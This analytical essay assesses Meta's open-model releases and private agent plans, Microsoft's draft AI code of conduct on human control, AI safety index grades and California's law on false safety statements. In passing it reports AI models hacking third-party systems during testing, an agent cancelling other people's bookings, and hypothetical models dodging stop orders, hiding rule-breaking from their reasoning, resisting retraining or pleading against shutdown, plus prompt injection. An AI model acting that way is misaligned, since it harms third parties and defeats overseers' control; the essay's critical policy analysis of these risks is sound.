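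Meta had a chance to show the arrangement at work in October, when it released its largest open model since the essay. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" but doesn't mention the board. The directors may have approved those thresholds and reviewed the model, or the arrangement may not have been in force yet. If those thresholds are the criteria Zuckerberg had in mind, the criteria are at least public, because Meta publishes its framework. Meta could settle the matter with two lines in each safety report stating when the directors approved the criteria and what they concluded about the release.

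### Two open models

Meta began to keep its promise on open models the same day, 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it 35 points on the firm's index of general ability, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta's previous open release 16 months earlier, and 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed flagship. Qwen3.6 27B, a rival open model of similar size, has 38.

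Software developers were pleased when Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software with few conditions. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called the release "great news" and recommended the model for private work because people can run it on their own machines. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it gains from such releases, but it had also needed an open model itself a few weeks earlier, when closed models refused to help it analyse an attack.

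Axios reported on the day of the essay that Meta would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Meta released it a little over nine weeks later as Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this model is version 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, and Meta says it can run on two powerful Apple desktop computers. The licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Meta describes its commercial terms as "limited" and says "many developers", though not all, can use the model for free.

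Meta kept its newest models closed. Developers could already find *Muse Spark 1.3* on Meta's website in late August. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that, by Meta's account, the open model is less capable than Muse Wonder, which came out three days earlier. This doesn't break the promise, because Zuckerberg had said "some". Customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's service, but on terms that Meta can change.

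Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and published detailed results in a model card, but it released the model before the full evaluation report, which it said would be "available soon". It had said the same about Muse Wonder that week. The delay matters more for an open model, because Meta can't recall the model if a reader of the report finds a serious mistake.

Meta also supplies tools for further training, which most people will use for ordinary purposes but some could use to undo the safety training. In July, Meta rated the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. If the open model has the same knowledge, its refusals matter less than what it can do once somebody has removed them. Meta writes in the announcement that the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but doesn't say whether it tested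 the model with its refusals removed. Such a test is the first thing to look for in the full report.

### A mode that Meta cannot read

Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode for personal agents, which would be a large change. Axios notes that Meta's policies in August let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its existing assistant, though it had recently added an incognito mode.

He compares the private mode to WhatsApp, but an agent is harder to protect. Meta's servers can pass along a WhatsApp message without reading it, whereas an agent has to read an email to answer it, and it does this on a computer in a data centre that Meta controls.

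Meta's planned solution is a confidential virtual machine, a sealed part of a server, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the people who run the server should not be able to look inside. Before sending any data, a user's phone can use the chip to verify which software is running there. Outside experts can then study that software to see whether it secretly copies information out. The method can work well, but outsiders can verify it only if the company publishes enough about its design and software.

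Zuckerberg recruited Moxie Marlinspike to build the system. Marlinspike founded Signal, the private messaging service whose encryption WhatsApp also uses, so hiring him is good evidence that Meta takes the job seriously. But Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September, before publishing the design. Zuckerberg described the confidential machine as an aim and said details would follow in the coming weeks, before a wider rollout. The Next Web points out that nobody outside Meta could check the claim until those details were published.

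Muse had other safeguards at launch. It started with permission to read email but not to send it, and it kept passwords and card numbers in a store that the agent could not open. Separate "sentinel" agents watched for attempts to trick it and asked for human review before logins, payments and sensitive transfers. These measures protect people from criminals and the agent's mistakes, but not from Meta.

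Daly complained in August that Zuckerberg had given no design and no delivery date. He added that encrypting a person's content would leave other records exposed, such as what the agent does and what it sends to other companies. If Muse books an appointment at a fertility clinic, for example, the clinic and the payment company will both know. Meta also agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier privacy order, as Daly noted, so it should expect users to want proof.

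The private mode also conflicts with Zuckerberg's proposal that laboratories help the police identify people who misuse their systems, because Meta can't report a user whose conversations it can't see. Meta could have software inside the sealed machine refuse dangerous requests without telling anyone. That would stop some attacks, but the attacker would be free to try again elsewhere. Zuckerberg doesn't explain which goal he would prioritize.

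For now, the open models offer the surest privacy, because somebody who runs Glimmer at home doesn't have to trust Meta's servers. However, Glimmer is a weaker model, and most of the billions of people Zuckerberg wants to reach don't own a suitable computer or know how to set one up.

### Computing power and the government

Zuckerberg's promise about computing power is the hardest to track, partly because it depends on other laboratories and cloud companies as well as Meta. If the total fell short, each company could blame the others. PPC Land notes that he gives no way to verify the split across companies.

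He also doesn't say what counts as a person's goal. According to PPC Land, Meta's largest AI system manages ad campaigns and brings in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion. A shoe shop that buys ads is pursuing its own goal, so Meta could say that the chips running this system are working for people. The Instagram users who see the ads might disagree. OpenAI's pledge had a similar gap, but it at least specified 20 percent and a period of four years.

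His proposals for the government are more practical, but some abilities may appear only late in training, so officials would have to test the finished models too. He offers officials access but no right to delay a release, so if they found a dangerous flaw a week before launch, the company would decide whether to wait. He warns that America could lose its lead through a delay of even a month, though he accepts that laboratories could take more time over new risks when they are more than a few months ahead. PPC Land sees the same conflict between safety and speed inside Meta, where a board that reviews every release may also slow the company down.

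Meta could have shared its models without waiting for all the laboratories to agree. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join a voluntary review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. Seven weeks later Zuckerberg was recommending that the whole industry adopt an even earlier form of access. That may show a real change of mind, but it would have been more convincing if he had named the first model Meta would share.

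Five days before the essay appeared, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, the third such case at an AI company in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta blamed an error by its outside testing partner, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026), and Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta comparing the incident to those at other companies. Zuckerberg's essay mentions the attack on Hugging Face but not this incident.

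### Critics of Meta's motives

Many critics think Zuckerberg wrote the essay to help Meta's business. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* says he publishes such pieces every so often for his company's purposes, and that he meant this one to counter a backlash against AI and Meta. PPC Land found that the 6,542-word essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times but never mentions advertising, Facebook or Instagram. Advertising had brought in $59.36 billion in the latest quarter, when Meta's capital spending was $31.08 billion. The only sum of money in the essay is a $50,000 bonus for teachers near a data centre in Louisiana.

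Daly calls the essay "a shareholder letter dressed up as a humanitarian manifesto". He says superintelligence for everyone on Earth is a market big enough to justify any amount of spending. Meta does face financial pressure. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

This is good evidence that Meta had commercial reasons to publish the essay, but poor evidence about whether it will keep its promises. Releasing Glimmer probably suited Meta, and Meta released it on the day. People who distrust Zuckerberg can also agree with him on policy, as Matt Lane of Fight for the Future does about shared access to open models. The motive is more useful for guessing which promises Meta will find hard to keep. A free agent and a small open model help Meta win users, whereas a board that delays a flagship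 model would cost it money.

In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026), formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, compares the essay with the company's conduct. He suspects that most of Meta's internal ethics and civil rights teams have gone, but he left Meta in March 2025 and may not know what replaced them. He also asks how a "balance of power" fits with Meta spending tens of millions of dollars against political candidates who favour regulating AI. The spending breaks no promise, because Zuckerberg openly opposes rules that slow releases. But his theory depends on people and governments being able to check companies, and Meta is paying to weaken one of those checks.

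Austin is less enthusiastic than the developers about open models. He writes that Meta still limits bullying and harassment on its own networks but doesn't hold its open models even to those weakened rules. This is largely unavoidable once a model runs on somebody else's computer, but it is a drawback that the developers who welcomed Glimmer and its licence had less reason to think about.

Petter Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, agrees that a single centralised superintelligence would be dangerous. His objection in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) doesn't depend on Meta's motives. Like Goertzel, he argues that equal access to an agent doesn't give people equal power while a few companies own the data centres. He adds that people need to decide together how to respond to a pandemic or climate change, and that a billion private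 assistants can't make those decisions for them.

Brandtzaeg also cites a court case that bears more directly on Meta's reliability. Days before the essay, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $567 million towards repairing harm from its products. An earlier penalty of $375 million came after a jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms. The case concerned social media and young people, and different staff work on AI, but it is still a reason to want outside checks on what Meta says about safety.

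404 Media reported that an Australian man asked his AI agent to sign him up for gym classes, and it hacked the booking system and cancelled other people's places. The agent was not Meta's, but the legal and safety boundaries Zuckerberg briefly mentions have to cover cases like this one, where an agent serves its user by harming other people.

His promise that Meta's agents will serve people's goals, "not ours", will be just as hard to keep. The Next Web cites a report that Zuckerberg wants Meta eventually to "take a very small cut of whatever the transaction is" when Muse buys something. Business owners can already connect Muse to Meta's advertising systems. If a mother asks Muse to find her a cheap pushchair, a neighbour's old one might suit her best, but Meta would earn nothing from it, while a new one from an advertiser could bring in both a fee and a cut of the price. Outsiders could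 test whose goals the agent serves by giving it a few hundred errands like this and counting how often it recommends the option that earns Meta nothing.

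## Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the MAI models that Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, builds. Users' preferences come third in the code, whereas Zuckerberg had promised in his essay five weeks earlier that Meta's agents would serve their users' goals. The code is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

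Microsoft worked on the draft for five or six months. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company held focus groups with members of the public and took advice from business leaders and from specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and linguistics. The company then opened the text to public comment for six weeks with Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).

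The draft is far more specific than the essay of November 2025. Suleyman wrote then that people must stay in control, and Microsoft now describes what a model should do when somebody tries to stop it, which is progress towards a plan. But most of the rules set out how models should behave rather than what Microsoft promises to do if they don't.

### Code first, customers second, users third

Bas Hennis, who writes for a firm that trains companies in AI compliance, says in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026) that the code takes priority, followed by the policies of "operators" and then the preferences of users. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products on MAI models. If a bank uses a model to answer its customers' questions, the bank is the operator and the customers are the users. The bank could tell the model to discuss only banking, and the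 model would then decline a customer's request for a poem.

Neither the bank nor its customers can override the red lines. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, making malicious deepfakes, and using deception or collusion to escape human oversight. The ban on cyberattacks covers exploit code (software that takes advantage of a flaw), intrusion procedures, target planning and ways to avoid detection.

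Security firms write exploit code to test their clients' defences, with the clients' permission. Because no operator can lift the ban, these firms would have to use another company's model. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when commercial models refused to help it analyse a real attack. Microsoft may think the ban is still worthwhile, since a model can't easily distinguish a hired tester from a criminal who claims to be one.

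The rules on human control are the most detailed part of Hennis's account. A model must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown. It must not disguise the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors. When it works alone, it has an agreed stopping condition, and once it meets that condition it can't continue or restart until somebody reauthorises it. It should have no more access to a computer system than the job needs, and it must flag operations with lasting effects before carrying them out.

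Gibson adds that models must keep their reasoning visible and may not expand their own goals. If a model delegates work to other AI systems, those systems must operate under limits at least as strict and shut down when ordered. This could be hard to enforce when the other system comes from a different developer and was not trained on the code. The MAI model could pass on the instructions and restrict the other system's access, or not delegate the work.

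A model rewarded only for finishing jobs may learn to get round anything that prevents it from finishing, including a person with an off switch, even if it has no feelings or will to live. Under Microsoft's draft code, a model should fail at its task if success would mean breaking the code in a meaningful way. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that any violation would count as a failure. In training, a model that finished a job by dodging a stop order would then score no better than one that never finished it.

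Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) describes this rule as a way to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The rule might help, but the OpenAI model in that attack was running without its usual safeguards. Developers sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. An MAI model in such a test would follow the code only if it had been trained to do so and the testers had left that training in place. Preventing a repeat also depends on how well Microsoft isolates its test environments.

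### A stop order at three in the morning

Suppose a freight company uses an MAI model to move its customer records to a new database overnight. The company tells the model to finish by six o'clock and not to stop for any reason. At three, Microsoft discovers a fault in the model that corrupts dates and orders the model to halt.

The freight company's instruction is an operator policy, so it ranks below the code, and the code requires the model to accept the correction. The model should stop, even though this leaves half the company's records in each database. It should report honestly what it has moved, and it can't start again until somebody authorises it. The company might reasonably be annoyed, but finishing the job first would have corrupted the other half of the records too.

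The model also has to distinguish a genuine order from a fake one. Under the draft, files, web pages, the output of software tools and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. This defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. If one of the customer records contained a line, supposedly from Microsoft, instructing the model to stop and email the database to a stranger, the model should treat the line as text and carry on. A real correction therefore needs a channel that outsiders can't imitate. Microsoft could also cut off the model's computing power, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an order.

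Stopping a model immediately can itself cause damage. If the model is halfway through writing a record, it would be sensible to let it finish or undo that record first, which takes a fraction of a second. But a model that is allowed to decide how long it needs to stop safely could use that to delay stopping. Engineers could set a fixed limit, such as two seconds, after which the system cuts the model off.

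The answer is less clear when a user gives the order to stop. A traveller might see an airline's booking agent buying her the wrong tickets and tell it to stop, while the airline's policy is to complete every purchase that has begun. Under the order of priority, the agent would follow the airline's policy, but the rule on interruption would require it to stop if the traveller counts as one of the "authorised people" whom Gibson mentions. It would be odd if she had no power to stop the agent when her money is at stake, so Microsoft would do well to state that a user can always halt an action taken on her behalf.

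If a Microsoft engineer told a model to write a tool for breaking into a rival's network, the model should refuse, because the red line on cyberattacks applies. But it should not resist being retrained by an engineer with the authority to do so. These rules are consistent, since a model can refuse a task without preventing people from changing it. But whoever authorises retraining can remove every other rule. This is a sensible design for someone who fears that AI will escape human control. It does not protect against the people in control, who were Zuckerberg's main worry, so any limits on them have to come from outside the model.

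### Duties that stay with the company

Microsoft acknowledges that the code has little binding force. Hennis reports that, in the conclusion, Microsoft calls the code a north star and does not guarantee that models meet that standard today. The code doesn't replace safety, legal or governance processes inside or outside the company, and the chain of command doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual duties. Operators take on responsibility for using the models appropriately. If the freight company's agent damaged a customer's records, the customer would have to rely on existing law and contracts, whatever the code required of the model.

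The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, includes the model MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and the code would apply to that model but not to the product around it. A programmer using Copilot could therefore have one request handled by a model that the code covers and the next by a model that it doesn't. The code leaves out the OpenAI systems that Microsoft sells, as did Suleyman's December 2025 promise to halt.

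Microsoft was not yet training its models on the document when it published the draft. In the preface, quoted by Tilo, it promised a revised version "toward the end of the year", to "guide our model development in 2027 and beyond". Suleyman was firmer in an interview carried by BNN Bloomberg, saying that after the consultation "it's going to be used to train the models that we build". A company can let a document guide development by giving it to its engineers, which takes much less work than training a model on it.

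Developers commonly train a model to follow such a code by writing thousands of situations in which the rules matter, such as being ordered to stop one step before finishing a job. The model produces several responses to each situation. People, or another model given the text of the code, grade the responses against the rules, and the developer adjusts the model to give high-scoring responses more often. The trained model tends to follow the rules, but the strength of that tendency depends on how well the practice situations match real ones.

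Training for visible reasoning is particularly tricky. If graders penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions breaking a rule, the model might learn to follow the rule or just to stop mentioning violations, and its reasoning would look better in both cases. Engineers can guard against this by comparing what a model writes with what it did. For instance, they can give it a chance to hide a mistake and then check its account against the server's logs.

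Compliance with the stopping rule is easier to test. Testers could start 10,000 long jobs, interrupt each at a random moment and count how many continued. They would then need to decide how many failures to accept. If customers issued a million stop orders a day, a model that obeyed 99.99 percent of them would still ignore a hundred. That failure rate may be tolerable for an agent that sorts holiday photographs but probably isn't for one that can make bank transfers, so a useful standard would become stricter as a model gets more access.

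The table scores the stopping rule and Microsoft's own promise about the code separately.

| Question | Rule for the model: stop when told | Microsoft's promise: revise the code and use it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Every MAI model | Microsoft AI |
| What do they do? | Stop, and stay stopped until somebody authorises a restart | Take comments, publish a revision and let it guide development |
| What triggers it? | An order from an authorised person, or the agreed stopping condition | Dates: six weeks for comments, a revision towards the end of 2026, use from 2027 |
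| How do they measure it? | By whether the model stops, with no guaranteed level of performance today | Anyone can see a revision; its effect on training is much harder to see |
| Who checks? | Human auditors, from whom the model may not hide information; customers can also run tests | Anyone, for the revision; Microsoft, for the training |
| What follows if they do not do it? | The model has failed its task; monitoring and incident response operate alongside the code | No new legal duty; existing law and contracts still apply |

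The stopping rule is a good commitment because it describes something people can observe. Hennis suggests that customers treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends and compare it with how the models behave. He says the stopping condition and the ban on hiding records from auditors are specific enough to test. He also warns customers not to rely on the code as a safeguard they can't verify. His firm sells compliance training, so he has a reason to tell companies they still have work to do, but his distinction between evidence of intent and a safeguard is a good one.

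Microsoft answers the last question by pointing to other measures that work alongside the code. Tilo quotes a list of them, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, deployment controls and incident response. These are the right way to deal with a model that misbehaves, but a customer would still want to know whether Microsoft would retrain the model, withdraw it or only record the incident. The company could turn the rule into a commitment of its own by adding, for example, "If a model ignores a valid stop order, we will tell affected customers within three days, and withdraw the model if we cannot correct the fault within thirty."

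The code could also fill a gap in Microsoft's frontier framework, which has listed loss of control as a risk since February but set no levels for it. Failures to obey the code would be a natural measure. For example, the framework could require Microsoft to hold back any model that ignored more than a set share of stop orders.

### From the 2025 essay to the code

The draft adds the most detail to Suleyman's promise to limit autonomy. His essay called for "real restrictions on autonomy" but did not describe any. The draft includes several, among them the stopping condition, minimal access and the ban on models expanding their own goals. Their strength depends partly on the customer, who could set a job to stop after an hour's work or "when all the invoices are paid", which may never happen. A limit on how long any job can run without a person's approval would prevent jobs from continuing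 indefinitely unchecked.

The draft would also require Microsoft's AI to communicate in ways that humans can understand, a rule the essay lacked. This could slow down groups of agents, since they might exchange information more efficiently in a code of their own. With this rule, Suleyman formalizes the tradeoff between capability and control that he accepted in 2025.

The promise of narrow systems changed more. Suleyman wrote in 2025 that Microsoft's systems would "tend towards the domain specific". In the draft, as quoted by Claims Journal, Microsoft rejects the race to build "an all-purpose superintelligence that could evade these safeguards". That wording would still allow an all-purpose superintelligence that the company believed could not evade the safeguards. Microsoft also accepts "compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability", but does not say by how much.

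The draft code partly shifts the limit from the system to the task. Models must stay within the bounds an operator requests, so a general model used by a hospital for diagnosis should stick to diagnosis. This is easier to apply than a limit on domains, which Suleyman never defined, and it suits the general reasoning model Microsoft already sells. But it is a weaker safeguard, because the model keeps its general abilities.

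Suleyman also wrote in 2025 that putting people first meant "ensuring accountability and transparency". The code applies this to models, which must be open with their auditors. For the company, accountability and transparency remain mostly something Suleyman talks about in interviews. Microsoft could be strict with its models and still withhold its own test results.

In one respect, the draft code is less reassuring than the essay but more believable. The essay described AI that would "always work for, in service of, people", whatever the state of alignment research. By calling the code a north star, Microsoft concedes that its models may not live up to it.

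Suleyman's view that containment comes before alignment also limits how far Microsoft can rely on the code. The code describes behaviours that Microsoft hopes to train into its models, so it is a form of alignment, however firmly Microsoft words the rules. Minimal access is closer to containment, because a model can't delete a database that it can't reach. If Suleyman is right about the order, Microsoft should have the barriers, monitors and off switches working before it relies on training to make a model stop.

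### "Not conscious"

Microsoft and Anthropic differ most sharply on whether an AI model could be conscious or have moral status. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, says the company is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status, according to BNN Bloomberg. Microsoft asserts that its AI "is not conscious and should not be designed to imitate consciousness", and rejects legal personhood for AI and the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights.

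Control of a model depends on people being willing to switch it off, and they would hesitate if they thought it could suffer. A model that pleaded convincingly for its life could keep itself running without getting past any technical barrier. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year might take its side against the company trying to correct it. Microsoft therefore has good reason to forbid its models from playing on such feelings, whether or not the models are conscious.

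The argument for control does not require the claim that models are not conscious. A developer can be unsure whether a model has experiences and still insist on being able to stop it, just as a vet restrains an animal that can feel pain. Some measures to protect a model's welfare would barely interfere with control. For example, a company that stored a retired model's weights instead of deleting them could still take the model out of service, and might later be able to reverse a mistake.

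Microsoft's position could also make a warning easier to miss. Suppose a model in testing repeatedly writes that it would prefer not to be retrained. If engineers treat this only as a lapse into human-sounding language, they may train away the statements without changing whatever produced them. A preference for avoiding correction is dangerous even in a system with no inner life, so the engineers should find out whether it affects what the model does before they correct how the model writes.

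Before the draft appeared, a reader who shared Suleyman's 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, feared that he would end up dismissing every ethical concern about digital minds. The draft comes close to doing so. Other critics expect competition to push companies towards models with long-term memory, more self-awareness and lasting autonomy. If they are right, Microsoft will find it harder to persuade customers that a companion is only a tool, and its rules for shutting a companion down will need to work even when users object.

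Suleyman said that Microsoft wanted comments on how AI should deal with somebody in a sensitive state and whether it should respect a user's boundaries. The six-week consultation ran until 26 October. It would be much more useful to outsiders if Microsoft published the substantive comments beside the revised code, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Otherwise readers could see that a rule had changed but not whether a customer, a philosopher or Microsoft's own sales staff had asked for the change.

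### Coordination without a date

Microsoft published the draft shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

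Suleyman avoided promising a pause. "There's no flat stop here," he told Bloomberg in an interview that Claims Journal carried. "We have to keep developing." He asked for "a little bit more caution and care". This doesn't strictly contradict his December 2025 promise to halt work on a system that might run away, since he could believe that Microsoft had no such system. But nobody can check whether Microsoft is using "a little bit more caution", and his earlier promise was clearer.

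Microsoft also had less to lose from a slowdown than its rivals. Suleyman hopes to release models that match the best in the world by 2027, and Microsoft could catch up sooner if the leaders slowed down. His support for pacing is therefore weaker evidence of what Microsoft would do if it were ahead, though this is no reason to reject pacing itself.

He was more definite about disclosure. He told Fortune that "now's the time for coordination", by which he meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that he declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact between the companies. Asked about outside evaluators who would work inside the laboratories, he listed several obstacles: finding a neutral party, defining the evaluators' role, setting a date and settling the details with regulators. Two days earlier,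 Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators permanent access.

These difficulties are much smaller for one company starting by itself than for a scheme that covers the whole industry. Microsoft already works with government institutes that evaluate AI models, so it doesn't need to find a third party. It could give one of them an MAI model and the draft code, and let the institute publish how often the model stopped when told to.

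## Grades, laws and audits that test what companies say

Nobody can force companies to do most of what they offer in the essays, such as Microsoft letting a government institute test its models. Outsiders can still hold a company to account for what it says by grading its plans publicly, taking a false statement to court, or sending in an auditor.

### How the AI Safety Index grades a plan for superintelligence

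The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre's nonprofit. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain, existential safety, concerns AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Its first indicator is whether a company has published a credible, detailed strategy for alignment, control and governance. The others cover how the company monitors models it uses internally, what safety research it publishes and how it supports outside researchers.

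The institute's staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which Meta and four others answered. The experts then graded the domains they knew best against a fixed scale, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. A company with As in five domains and an F in existential safety would therefore get a B+ overall, so the existential safety grade is more useful than the overall grade for judging a company's plans for superintelligence.

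The table gives the overall grade first and the existential safety grade second. The 2024 grades come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the December 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C, D+ | C+, D | C+, D | C+, D+ |
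| OpenAI | D+, D- | C, F | C+, D | C, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+, D | C-, D- | C, D | C, D |
| Meta | F, F | D, F | D, F | D+, F |
| xAI | D-, F | D, F | D, F | F, F |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

Meta has climbed from an F to a D+ overall but has failed existential safety every time. Small changes in the overall letter grade mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and Meta's 1.32 is just above the 1.3 cutoff for a D+.

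The reviewers gave Meta some credit for starting to engage with the risks of frontier AI, and the institute lists Meta's loss-of-control rules among the industry's constructive attempts. The reviewers still judged those attempts "entirely inadequate" and found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies. According to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025), the verdict in the December edition had been much the same: no company had a plan for safe superintelligence.

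The evidence stops in June 2026, so nobody has yet graded Meta's August essay. One of the panel's complaints was that Meta's framework gave the board no power over releases. Zuckerberg's promise of board review may partly address this.

Microsoft is missing because the institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, using rankings from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The panel has therefore not assessed Suleyman's essay, the draft code or Microsoft's framework. If Suleyman meets his aim of matching the world's best models by 2027, Microsoft should qualify.

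A company could fairly complain that the institute is not neutral. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, so a company that thinks a ban is bad policy loses credit. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Both indicators are in the information-sharing domain, so they can't explain Meta's F in existential safety.

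The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it and that it is hard to distinguish a poor plan from poor disclosure, so a company with an excellent but secret plan would get a failing grade. That would be a serious fault in a measure of how safe a company is, but it matters less for judging public promises, since outsiders can't hold a company to a plan they haven't seen.

The reviewers' comments also need checking. One wrote that Meta leaves its "thresholds undisclosed", which seems to contradict the example pass marks in Meta's April framework. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed on Meta's F.

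A high grade is also weak evidence of how a product behaves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores do not certify any model. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic ranked first while facing questions about whether the US military had used its technology in a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used.

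The only penalty for a bad grade is embarrassment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute was grading them twice a year at the time.

### When optimism counts as puffery

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shareholders can sue those that mislead investors. These cases require a statement that a reasonable person would take as fact and that would matter to a decision. Companies aren't liable for what courts call "puffery", which is a claim too vague or too plainly exaggerated for anyone to rely on.

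In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a factual claim once Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost the case because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

Courts often treat corporate codes the same way. Investors sued the insurer Cigna after regulators found serious failings in its Medicare business. Their case relied partly on statements about integrity and obeying the law in Cigna's code of ethics. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), another appeals court ruled that such statements were too generic to rely on. Microsoft would probably make a similar argument if an investor sued over its draft code, which it describes as a north star.

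Companies fare worse when someone can check their claims against the facts. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about using AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data in its investment models, but it had not. The SEC could check this claim, which was much more modest than a prediction of a new era for humanity.

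Promises are harder to challenge, because a broken promise isn't necessarily a false statement. The person suing usually has to show that the speaker never meant the promise or knew something that made it misleading. Securities law also protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings.

Companies choose their words differently when they could be liable for them. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences" and that it may face unpredictable legal claims (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Investors can sue over a prospectus that hides a known risk, so the company has a strong reason to disclose it.

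### California's rule against false safety statements

California's Senate Bill 53 goes further than the general law on deception. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meta and Microsoft earn far more than that, so whether the law covers them depends on how much computing they use to train their models.

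A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests models against them
- chooses safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased weights from theft
- responds to safety incidents
- makes sure its own staff follow the framework
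- manages the risk that a model used internally gets round human oversight

The developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

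The law also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation, or about four minutes of Meta's recent capital spending. A public finding that Meta had lied about catastrophic risk would hurt it far more than the fine.

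A large developer can also be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, so a promise can have more legal force there than in an executive's essay. Suppose Meta promises to test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, and later skips a test. The skipped test is itself a violation if the promise is in Meta's framework, but if Zuckerberg made the promise only in an essay, a prosecutor has to argue about what he meant at the time.

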